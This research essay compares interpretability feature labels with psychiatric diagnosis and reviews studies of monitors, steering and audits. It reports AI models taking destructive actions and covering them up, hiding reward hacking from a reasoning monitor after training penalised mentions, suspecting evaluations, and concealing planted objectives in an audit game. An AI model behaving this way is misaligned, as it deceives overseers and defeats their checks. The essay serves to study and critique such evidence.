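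The card's summary lacks this care. It lists the safety block together with the two cover-ups and concludes that early versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive". In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 still takes some reckless or destructive actions for users, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The April card had reported "some degree of awareness" in particular episodes. Anthropic may have had stronger evidence about the newer model, but "aware" can still mean either that information about the risk was present in the activations or, as most readers will assume, that the model knew it was doing wrong and carried on.

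### Four habits that turn a description into a thing

Writers on ADHD make similar shifts. *ADHD and reification* (te Meerman, Freedman and Batstra, 2022) describes four ways in which textbooks, research articles, websites and videos present a classification of behaviour as a disease that causes the behaviour. The researchers collected examples until they found no new types, so their study shows how this happens but not how often. They also openly criticise calling ADHD a brain disorder.

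A "symptom" is a sign of disease, so a doctor who counts a child's "symptoms" of ADHD has already assumed that the child has a disease. Some critics prefer the word "criteria" for this reason. One well-known expert told parents that ADHD splits the brain in half like a meat-cleaver, which treats a classification as something that can attack a child. In AI, the phrase "strategic manipulation feature" has a similar effect, because it attributes manipulation to a part of the model before anyone has tested what that part does.

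Second, a name can lead people into logical errors. One article states that ADHD "results in inattention, impulsivity, and hyperactivity", which is circular because children are diagnosed with ADHD for showing those behaviours. It would be equally circular to say that a model searched for the grading criteria because its manipulation feature was active, if researchers gave the feature that name only because it fires on such searches. Another error is to apply an average to every individual. The largest study of brain anatomy in ADHD found small average differences between groups and concluded that patients "do have altered brains", although many people with the diagnosis have brains of ordinary size. Researchers would make the same mistake with a language model if they computed a direction from the average of many deceptive answers and then treated its strength on one answer as proof that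 the answer is deceptive.

The third, genetic reductionism, means attributing too much to genes. About half of the Dutch university textbooks that te Meerman and colleagues discuss gave only the high heritability estimates from twin studies, usually 70 to 80%. Only a quarter mentioned that DNA studies had failed to reproduce them. This criticism goes too far if it implies that inheritance matters little, because many genetic variants could each have a tiny effect. The counterpart in AI is to assume that evidence from inside a model must be deeper than evidence from its behaviour. For example, the newsletter writer kenhuangus reported that the white-box analysis of Mythos Preview "confirmed what the behavior implied". In the leaked-answer case, it would be more accurate to say that the model's behaviour and written reasoning confirmed the labels.

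Finally, te Meerman and colleagues describe "textual silence", the omission of facts that would make readers doubt the category. The youngest children in a school class are about twice as likely as the oldest to receive an ADHD diagnosis, which suggests that some of those diagnosed are only immature for their year. None of the 43 textbooks in one sample mentioned this in its section on ADHD. With features, the omitted facts are usually how often the feature fires on innocent transcripts and which other features fired at the same time. Hundreds of features may fire on a single token, so an investigator who already suspects concealment has many chances to find one whose name fits that suspicion.

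Omissions also build up as other people summarise the work. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, repeated the labels in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It wrote that Anthropic's tools had "surfaced features related to concealment, strategic manipulation" and attempts to avoid suspicion, and it matched the indicators in the card to its own framework for monitoring loss of control. The verb "surfaced" suggests that the concealment was already in the model and the tools found it. Insurers needed a yes or no from the DSM, and a monitoring framework similarly has little room for the detail that a verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate.

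### How much the evidence counts in a judgement of risk

Anthropic uses findings like these in its larger argument about safety. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment, which includes the system cards' interpretability findings.

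Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

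These conclusions concern the whole body of evidence, not feature labels in particular, but they imply that the labels should count for little in the overall judgement. If the reassurance comes mostly from what the models cannot yet do, it hardly depends on whether a "deception" feature stayed inactive, and it will weaken as the models improve.

### The "pain" direction

A name can also affect how researchers interpret their own results. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They had first tried SAE features in three models, but those labelled "pain and suffering" often responded to something else. So they wrote 200 sentences, half about physical pain, grief, humiliation, moral injury or repeated failure, and half about topics such as fear, anger, bad news and painless sensations.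 They subtracted the average activations on the second half from those on the first, then removed the patterns that varied most among the second half.

The resulting direction separated the two kinds of sentence well in every model, with an AUC of at least 0.91 on held-out sentences. It is less clear whether the direction represents pain in particular. Its similarity was only 0.12 to a fear direction and 0.21 to a negative-emotion direction, but low values were almost inevitable because the calculation subtracted sentences about fear and anger. When Tagliabue and colleagues calculated all the directions by comparison with neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

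Some of the separation comes from the words alone. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats part of the analysis with word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. A direction built from these vectors separated pain sentences from everyday statements with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88, although word vectors cannot feel pain. Tagliabue and colleagues reply that word vectors do not reproduce their more interesting finding, which is that the direction in language models was much stronger when a user mistreated the model than when a user described their own suffering. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations in the language models, compared with −0.44 to 0.30 for the word vectors.

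The name "pain" fits the details of that finding rather badly. Of 21 kinds of conversation, those about a user's physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, scored lowest, below casual chat. Gaslighting and repeated rejection of the model's work scored highest. When the researchers added the direction to neutral prompts, the models wrote that they were failures, worthless or unloved, and rarely mentioned a body. "Worthlessness" would describe these results at least as well as "pain", and it might not have led anyone to test whether the model wanted relief.

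Tagliabue and colleagues ran that test with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, after training them to stop automatically denying that they have feelings. The models had to choose between two buttons. In one version, the first button would delete the user's poems and family photos, and the second would flip a switch connected to nothing. The 32-billion-parameter model chose deletion in 75% of trials with the pain direction added, compared with 13% with a random direction and none without steering. The pain direction made it choose to delete its own weights just as often, but did not change its accuracy on factual questions. This is good evidence that the direction can disrupt the model's avoidance of harm.

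The steered model showed no sign of wanting the pain to stop. It pressed a button that offered relief with no drawback in 56% of trials, compared with 86% without steering. It was also less likely to press the button that deleted the photos when that button promised relief as well. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse, so its choices may not reflect a preference.

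The paper's subtitle states that models represent harm directed at themselves "and act on it", but they did so only when researchers injected the direction. In conversations where users insulted or gaslit the model and nobody steered it, the direction was active and the model chose the harmful button in 0 of 560 cases. (Deleting someone's photos is an extreme option, and the model might still have chosen a milder harm.)

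Tagliabue and colleagues suggest several explanations for the lack of relief-seeking. The direction may differ from animal pain in an important way, or steering may overload the model's decision-making. The direction may also correspond to "passive coping", the state of an animal that has stopped trying to escape. Passive coping is a reasonable hypothesis, but it makes the name very hard to refute, because seeking relief and ignoring it would both count as signs of pain. Similarly, they note that weak physical pain would be expected in a system without a body. Someone who knew the direction only by a number would probably have listed both results as reasons to call it something else.

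They do not claim that the models consciously feel anything, and they accept that steering might make a model play a character in pain, or that the direction might be a concept of pain and not a painful state. Asking the models does not help much either. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models do not report pain states that researchers inject. The study compared the pain direction with random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions equally, so that a model that only noticed a disturbance would not appear to be reporting pain.

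Press coverage kept the disclaimers but gave the name more prominence. Lake's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, put "pain" in quotation marks and stated early on that the findings do not show that models feel anything. But according to the headline, turning up the signal "made them delete a user’s family photos". There were no photos, and whichever button a model pressed, the only reply was "Done". The article's main example is the button that offered relief, which the model pressed in 55% of trials, so a reader could easily picture a suffering machine that sacrifices the photos to end its pain. Cameron Berg, one of the researchers, told Lake that the method was like putting a person in an fMRI machine to see where the brain "naturally lights up". Poldrack warned about the conclusions people draw from such images.

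## Where the comparison with psychiatry holds and where it fails

Psychiatry's history is a useful warning for interpretability only if similar causes are at work in both fields. Put as an argument about psychiatry, the history has four steps:

1. Psychiatrists chose diagnostic categories that clinicians could agree on.
2. People took this agreement as a sign that the categories were valid.
3. Funders, regulators and insurers began to require the categories.
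4. Researchers therefore seldom gathered evidence that could have shown the categories to be wrong.

### The argument applied to feature labels

Agreement plays a similar part in choosing labels. A label gets a high detection score if an evaluator model can apply it, much as a DSM checklist did well if a second clinician reached the same diagnosis. But agreement plays no part in choosing features, which come out of an SAE's training before anyone has named them. A feature is therefore a definite direction whatever anyone calls it. When a label turns out to be wrong, researchers can re-examine the direction itself, whereas psychiatrists who doubt the criteria for depression have nothing so definite to re-examine.

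There is good evidence that people read too much into labels, but less evidence that detection scores are the reason. The overstatements in research papers came largely from verbs such as "encodes", and Anthropic's statements about what its models were "aware" of relied on the names of features. Both would probably have appeared even if nobody had computed detection scores.

Grammar may matter more than disclaimers. Veldmeijer, Terlouw and colleagues (2024), in *From diagnosis to dialogue*, note that DSM-III denied assuming that its categories were validated entities. Yet it was still designed as if each pattern of symptoms were the sign of an underlying pathology, and "you are anxious" became "you have anxiety". Researchers make the same change when they go from "this passage is about deceit" to "the model has a deception feature".

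The evidence is thinnest on whether institutions require particular labels, and it is not established that any auditor or regulator does. Barez and colleagues propose that regulators treat automatic explanations as weak evidence until people or causal tests have confirmed them, which would discourage such a rule. A rule would also be hard to write. Funders could require DSM diagnoses partly because they could point to one manual, whereas interpretability researchers don't agree on what they are labelling. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, entries on an SAE's list and parts of circuits among the things the field calls features.

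So far, only habit governs which feature labels people use. Anthropic chose its own list of concepts to look for in Mythos Preview, and a policy organisation matched the resulting labels to its monitoring framework, but neither decision binds anyone else. Such habits can become fixed, though. The philosopher Ian Hacking argues that institutions "firm up the classifications" they work with. In *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007), he imagines Persian officials sorting conquered subjects into peoples to make taxation and recruitment easier, until the subjects begin to classify themselves the same way. If developers had to report on a fixed list of labelled features with every new model, they would have a reason to keep the list even after someone had found a better one.

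The last step of the argument does not describe interpretability today. Within two years of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, researchers had reported that labels scored well on random networks, that SAEs changed with the seed, and that the coffee feature fires on coffins. In psychiatry, NIMH began developing its alternative to the DSM about thirty years after DSM-III. However, the critics of labels worked on open models, because outsiders need a model's weights to examine its features. Anthropic does not release the weights of Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't run the same tests on the labels in its system card. This makes evidence against labels hardest to gather for some of the models whose safety matters most.

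### What researchers can do with a model and not with a patient

Researchers can copy a model and change one message to see what difference it makes. A psychiatrist can't run a close equivalent of this experiment on a patient, such as finding out how the patient would feel today if yesterday's bad news had never arrived.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones. An obvious name for it is "valence", the psychologists' word for how good or bad something is. The models moved through a maze in a text game until an unavoidable wind carried them to a square worth either +15 or −15 points. Each run was paired with another that had the same maze and wind, but in only one of the two did a message announce, three moves ahead, where the wind would take the player. If the direction measured how good the outcome was,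 its value should not have depended on how the model found out.

It mattered a great deal. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, Li and colleagues computed the direction from announced runs. It separated good outcomes from bad with an AUC of 0.83 on such runs, but only 0.58 on unannounced ones, although the game had stated the change in score in both. The share of the separation above chance that carried over was

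(0.58 − 0.50) / (0.83 − 0.50) ≈ 0.24.

The researchers also edited finished transcripts. Swapping the announcement for its opposite slightly reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes, while swapping the sentence about where the player had landed removed only 18% of it. The direction therefore depended mostly on the announcement made beforehand.

The same setup allowed two tests of the use claim. Adding the direction at its natural strength changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while adding random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. But removing the direction barely weakened the effect of a real announcement. A measure of how differently the model moved after good and bad announcements fell from 0.313 to 0.303. Someone who had only added the direction would have overestimated how much the model normally relies on it.

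Researchers can also record every activation in an open model, so unlike the researchers who ran the psychiatric gene studies of the 1990s, they don't have to decide in advance what will be important. If an interpretability team keeps the model and its transcripts, it can later compute whatever it didn't record the first time.

A list of features is also easier to replace than a list of diagnoses. Nineteen years passed between DSM-IV and DSM-5, but researchers can rebuild a list of features in days, and one team trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 for a single paper. Researchers can then run old transcripts through the new SAE and check which findings still hold, so a new list need not make older findings unusable, as Allen Frances feared new diagnoses would.

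### What makes labels harder to correct than diagnoses

The DSM contains a few hundred diagnoses, and committees argued over them. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 12 million features, not counting those that never fired in testing. Barez and colleagues give the example of human experts reviewing 5% of automatic explanations. For this SAE, that would be about 600,000 labels. At one minute each, one person would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to review them for one layer of one model. In practice, people reread very few labels, mostly for features that have already attracted attention.

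Mistakes in feature labels are also less independent than mistakes in psychiatric diagnosis. Two psychiatrists who trained in different places may have different bad habits, so their disagreements can reveal mistakes. Barez and colleagues warn that when a single explainer model writes all the labels, a systematic error can affect every feature it describes. Adding an evaluator model may not help much if both models were trained on similar text and make the same error on a passage.

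English may not have words for what a feature responds to. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) looks for features that track dimensions people use to give abstract concepts their meaning, such as the senses, social life and time. Most of the features that correlated strongly with these dimensions had no obvious meaning. The feature chosen for time had a correlation of only 0.37, and its automatic label was "Value-laden outcomes, advantages and setbacks". The problem could be in the SAE or the label, but the model may also divide up these concepts differently from people.

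A patient can object that a description doesn't fit. Asking a model whether a description fits is a poor substitute, because models can produce fluent explanations of themselves that don't match their computation. Barez and colleagues add that a model may tend to confirm whatever hypothesis the question suggests.

Psychiatrists can also check a diagnosis by waiting to see whether the patient recovers, or by asking about the patient's relatives. The results were often disappointing, but they were evidence independent of the symptom checklist. Researchers have few such checks for features. Most labels come from text, most tests of those labels use more text, and there are few confirmed cases of a model deceiving someone that could be used to test a "deception" label.

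An artificial task can supply an independent outcome. In the maze, Li and colleagues could calculate a standard figure for the points still to be earned and check whether the direction helped predict it. In the original Qwen3-4B, the direction contributed about 3% of the explained variation in that figure. After they trained the model on the maze and recomputed the direction, it contributed about 38%, so "value" was a much better name for the direction in the trained model than in the original. Researchers have no such running score for honesty towards a user.

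### Whether a model can change in response to its labels

Patients who learn their diagnosis may change how they behave, which may then lead experts to revise the category. Hacking called this the "looping effect". His main example in the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in unhappy people who seemed to have two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17 personalities per patient. Therapists drew out more of them as part of the treatment, and the growing number became part of the standard description. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting a set of wholly distinct personalities, and patients then stopped having them.

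Looping doesn't show that a condition is imaginary. Hacking thinks there plainly were high-functioning autistic people in 1950, but that there was not yet a recognised way to live as one or to understand oneself in those terms.

A model isn't normally told the labels of its features, so it can't respond to them as a patient responds to a diagnosis. But Hacking also mentions a rival view that treatments, rather than ideas, change people. Training can change a model whether or not the model understands the category behind the training, just as bacteria become resistant to a drug without any knowledge of how doctors classify them.

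One possible route is training data, since developers publish labels and system cards that later models may learn from. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the amount of text about AI systems in the training data. They asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. That rate rose to 51% when about 1% of the training text consisted of added stories and articles about AIs behaving badly, and fell to 9% when the added text described AIs behaving well.

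The researchers had written the added documents to match those scenarios. On questions with no matching documents, the good examples still reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples made no difference. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model that had read about bad AIs chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model did. So text about AI can change how a model behaves, but text about bad AIs seems to have only a weak harmful effect. The study measured the models' choices, not their features, so reading about a "deception feature" might teach a model to talk about itself in those terms without changing what that feature does.

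Penalising a named signal during training is a more direct route, and Google has an example involving text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while characteristics of solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

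If those characteristics are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. This was one small run, separate from any production model.

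The result may not carry over to features, because a model can drop a word more easily than it can reorganise its activations. But a penalty on a "deception" feature would create a similar problem. Training could reduce the penalty by making the model more honest. It could also leave the model just as deceptive, with other directions producing the deception, which is plausible given how many directions control refusal. Or the model's activations could shift until the old direction no longer matched anything useful. In the last two cases, the feature would keep its label but stop firing. If researchers then trained a new SAE, labelled its features and penalised those too, the classification and the model would each keep changing in response to the other, as in Hacking's loop.

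A loop could also form among the models that write the labels. Hacking distinguishes the people a classification describes from the experts who apply it, but in interpretability one model can fill both roles, because some explainers begin as copies of the model they describe. Barez and colleagues warn that developers may use automatic explanations to improve models that later write explanations. Errors could then reinforce one another, and scores could rise without anyone understanding the models better. They don't report that this has happened.

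### Provisional names and useful detectors

Someone could object that every science begins with provisional names. Doctors named general paresis long before anyone found the bacteria that cause it, and the name did no harm. Researchers also need some way to search through millions of features. *VASAE* (2026), which describes a way to name features while training an SAE, treats naming as a "preliminary indexing tool". It warns that a named feature can make an interpretation look more complete than it is, and recommends stating which question a feature is meant to answer and what evidence supports that use.

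The objection is right about names used as an index. The problem arises when researchers use a name as a premise, as in "the concealment feature fired, so the model was concealing something". To keep a name provisional, they also have to say what would make them give it up. Li and colleagues stated that a direction for the valence of an outcome should give the same reading however the model learned of the outcome. The readings differed, so they rejected that interpretation and kept the weaker claim that the direction has something to do with value. Under the hypothesis of passive coping, the "pain" direction had no such test.

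Some evidence suggests that the field can correct its own language. Ronge and colleagues observe that Anthropic's earlier posts sometimes suggested that features were broadly interpretable, while its later work on steering was more cautious about labels. But the DSM's introductions were also cautious, and most people who relied on its categories ignored the caution.

The other objection is that a detector can be useful without picking out a natural kind. Patil and Giordano (2010), in *On the ontological assumptions of the medical model of psychiatry*, point out that grouping lungfish with cows makes sense to an evolutionary biologist but would be impractical for a fisherman. A group of suspicious transcripts could likewise be useful to an auditor even if the model produced them by unrelated mechanisms.

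This is correct, and it is the best reason to keep using features with imperfect labels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates six levels of claim about a feature. One of the weaker claims is that a decoder can recover the feature's value from the activations. Stronger claims are that researchers have found the right direction, that changing the feature changes behaviour by the route they describe, and that their account predicts the results of new experiments. A detector only requires that the value be recoverable, which can be true even if nobody can identify the underlying directions.

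A detector's usefulness depends on a link between its signal and the thing people care about. People can rely on a smoke alarm without any theory of fire because fires keep producing smoke and don't adapt to avoid detection. A "deception" detector could be just as reliable on the transcripts used to test it and then fail after developers had trained the model not to trigger it. To know whether the link would survive that training, they would need to understand why the feature fires when the model deceives, which they can't learn from the detector's past success.

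## Checks that limit misplaced confidence in a label

Unlike a detector's past success, other checks can show why a feature fires, if each one matches the claim it is meant to support. For example, reading more of the text on which a "deception" feature fires supports only the claim about what activates the feature.

### Checking when a feature fires

People usually see only a feature's strongest firings. To check the rest, a researcher can divide the firings into bands by strength, draw passages at random from each band, and ask someone to judge them without seeing the label. Suppose a feature labeled "deceit" fires on 10,000 tokens. The text is about deceit in 95% of the 100 strongest firings, 40% of the next 900, and 5% of the remaining 9,000. The label fits (95 + 360 + 450) / 10,000, or about 9%, of all the firings, although someone who read only the top twenty passages would think it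 nearly perfect.

An auditor who counts any strength above zero as a hit will include weak firings that may have little effect in the model. One remedy is to attach a threshold to the label, such as "deceit, above strength 4". Strong firings can also fall outside the label. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare second role involving tornadoes. They ask a judge model whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and they also ask it to simulate the firing from the description, which is harder when the description is vague.

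Near-miss texts resemble what the label describes but lack its essential part. For a "deception" feature, *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features against standards from several sciences, suggests sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical questions. It also asks whether a rival label would fit equally well, since the feature might respond to long sentences, or to formal language with negations. A researcher could test the second possibility with four sets of passages: formal and deceitful, formal and honest, casual and deceitful, and casual and honest. If the feature fired on both formal sets and neither casual one, its label should mention style, not deceit. McCann's discrimination score would provide a similar check for neighbouring features.

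Before testing a label, it helps to decide what result would show that it is wrong. *Case Study* objects that a feature's failure to fire on deceptive text can't show this, because people defined the feature by when it fires. The objection holds for the passages used to choose the label, but new passages can still show that the label is wrong, as the passages about coffins did for "references to coffee".

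### Checking what a feature does

A change in output after steering a feature does not by itself confirm the feature's label, because steering in other directions might have had the same effect. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to make a probe for catching backdoored models. This worked no better than steering in random directions.

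A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Researchers who want to rule out side effects therefore need to examine the kind of output people will use.

Comparing a feature with its neighbours is a stricter test than comparing it with random features. Removing a "deception" feature should reduce lying but leave the model able to write a story about a liar or do arithmetic, and removing a nearby "secrecy" feature should reduce lying less. *Case Study* sets out a grid of such comparisons and reports that even the best-studied features have results in only two cells, which cover the effects of removing and amplifying a feature on its own subject. This slightly overstates the gap, since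 Mueller and colleagues did measure effects on unrelated concepts, but comparisons with neighbours are rare.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change behaviour. Researchers could therefore check which later parts of the model use a feature before steering it.

### A steering result that misleads

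A result can be misleading even if it passes the comparison with random features. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* builds on a 2024 finding by Ferrando and colleagues that some features in Gemma 2 2B distinguish things the model can recall facts about from things it can't. Such features look promising for reducing hallucination, in which a model makes up an answer when it lacks the facts.

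Vicentino found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason. The feature distinguished known items from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary probe and 0.859 for a direction computed by subtracting averages. The 95% confidence intervals for the feature (0.731 to 0.898) and the probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap a good deal, and Vicentino calls the two statistically indistinguishable. If so, the feature's advantage would have to be that people can understand it.

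Steering that one feature did not make the model refuse at more appropriate times. Removing the 200 top-ranked features, about 0.3% of the list, did have an effect, 4 to 8 standard deviations away from the effect of removing random sets of 200. Someone could have stopped testing there and concluded that these features control whether the model admits ignorance.

Vicentino instead had Claude check whether the answers were correct. On subjects the model was supposed to know, removing the features raised the share of wrong answers from 62% to 77% and lowered the share of correct ones from 8% to 0%. The remaining responses, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%, which suggests that the model attempted more questions even though it got fewer right.

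Only 8% of the answers were correct to begin with, so the experiment can't show much about what these features do when the model can answer correctly. It does show that a comparison with random features tests only whether the named features matter more than others. To find out whether they do what their name suggests, researchers have to measure the outcome the name implies, which here was whether the answers were true.

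### Substituting something else for the named categories

A name can also get credit for a prediction that didn't depend on it. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, tested this with an older kind of named feature. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program that counts how often a person uses words from categories such as negative emotion or references to the self. Researchers often use it to study the language of people with depression. Yeh and colleagues added the LIWC categories to classifiers that already had other measurements of speech and text, and then replaced the categories with three kinds of substitute:

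1. Rotated categories, in which each new number mixes many of the old ones. Nearly all the information is still there, but no number corresponds to a named category.
2. Shuffled categories, in which each participant gets someone else's real profile.
3. Random categories, in which each number comes separately from the range of real values, so that even the profiles are unrealistic.

If the classifier does better with the real categories than with the shuffled ones, the real categories carry information about the particular person. If it also does better than with the rotated ones, the original categories help it, although Yeh and colleagues warn that this could reflect how the classifier handles its inputs rather than what the categories mean.

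In five collections of English and Chinese recordings and transcripts, each with 52 to 275 participants, none of the planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The method could find larger effects, since a standard numerical summary of the transcripts differed more from its own shuffled and random versions. But five collections give the test very little statistical power. The test flips the sign of each collection's difference, which allows only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. If it was two-sided, its p-value could not have gone below 2/32, or about 0.06, so no effect of any size could have passed the usual 5% threshold. The null result is therefore only weak evidence that the categories add nothing.

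The design is still worth copying. Suppose an auditor feeds fifty named SAE features into a classifier that flags suspicious transcripts. If a rotated version of those features works equally well, the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that any of the fifty names is correct. The names might still help people read the results, and Yeh and colleagues defend LIWC on similar grounds.

### Looking for silence where the behaviour occurs

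To test whether a named feature is one of the model's real concepts, researchers can look for it in sparse autoencoders trained from other random seeds and measure it in settings other than those where they found it. But an auditor who wants to treat an inactive feature as evidence that a behaviour is absent most needs confirmed cases of that behaviour and a count of how often the feature fails to fire on them.

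If a feature fires on every lie in a small test, that is only weak evidence that it rarely misses lies. If it misses a share m of lies, the chance that it fires on all n lies in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a test with no misses. That rate is almost 10% after 30 confirmed lies and about 1% after 300, and it applies only to lies like those in the test.

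### Asking a second method: natural language autoencoders

When confirmed cases are scarce, researchers can check whether an independent method supports the same conclusion. The activation verbalizer that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview is half of such a method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in full. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, starts as two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations at one token and writes a description in ordinary language. The other half, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to recover the activations. Writing h for the activations, z for the description and R(z) for the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

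‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The NLAs in the paper eventually accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the two halves could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

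However, the verbalizer learned to write such descriptions partly from summaries it was trained on before the main training. In these summaries, Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest success involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

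The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is unusually good corroboration because the data exist independently of the NLA's output.

The second case is closer to deception. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

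They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they contributed more than a feature for the tool's 92. This supports the part about arithmetic. The conclusion that there was no plan to deceive still depends on the verbalizer not mentioning one at earlier tokens, and the graph doesn't test that.

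The researchers also used NLAs to study whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested when it didn't mention any suspicion. They had no way to observe the model's belief directly, so they changed conditions that ought to affect it:

1. They compared transcripts from tests with transcripts from ordinary use.
2. They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested.
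3. They rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic.

The descriptions changed as expected. The NLA flagged 4% of coding transcripts from ordinary use, and both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about being tested. Rewriting the prompts lowered the rate or left it the same on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. These results are good evidence that the measure rises and falls with suspicion, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim it measures how strong the suspicion is.

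An auditor should worry about omissions like those in one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer. The NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did, partly because the researchers applied the NLA to only fifty tokens of each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

#### What NLAs get wrong

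NLA descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce it. For example, the NLA's description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were true more often than statements about specific details, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They therefore trust repeated themes and are wary of details.

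This rule comes from statements that people could check against the text. Applying it to statements about what the model was planning assumes that the verbalizer makes the same kinds of mistake in both cases. A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that isn't in the activations. Probes and SAEs apply much simpler calculations to the activations, so they are less able to add information that isn't there.

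Researchers can reduce uncertainty about a description by editing it and testing how the edit affects the model. In one experiment, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction did. However, the setting was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

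### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test how often such tools lead to the right conclusion by planting a flaw in a model and giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

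The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model represented its odd habits as documented flaws in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the model's training data. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found references to known reward-model biases.

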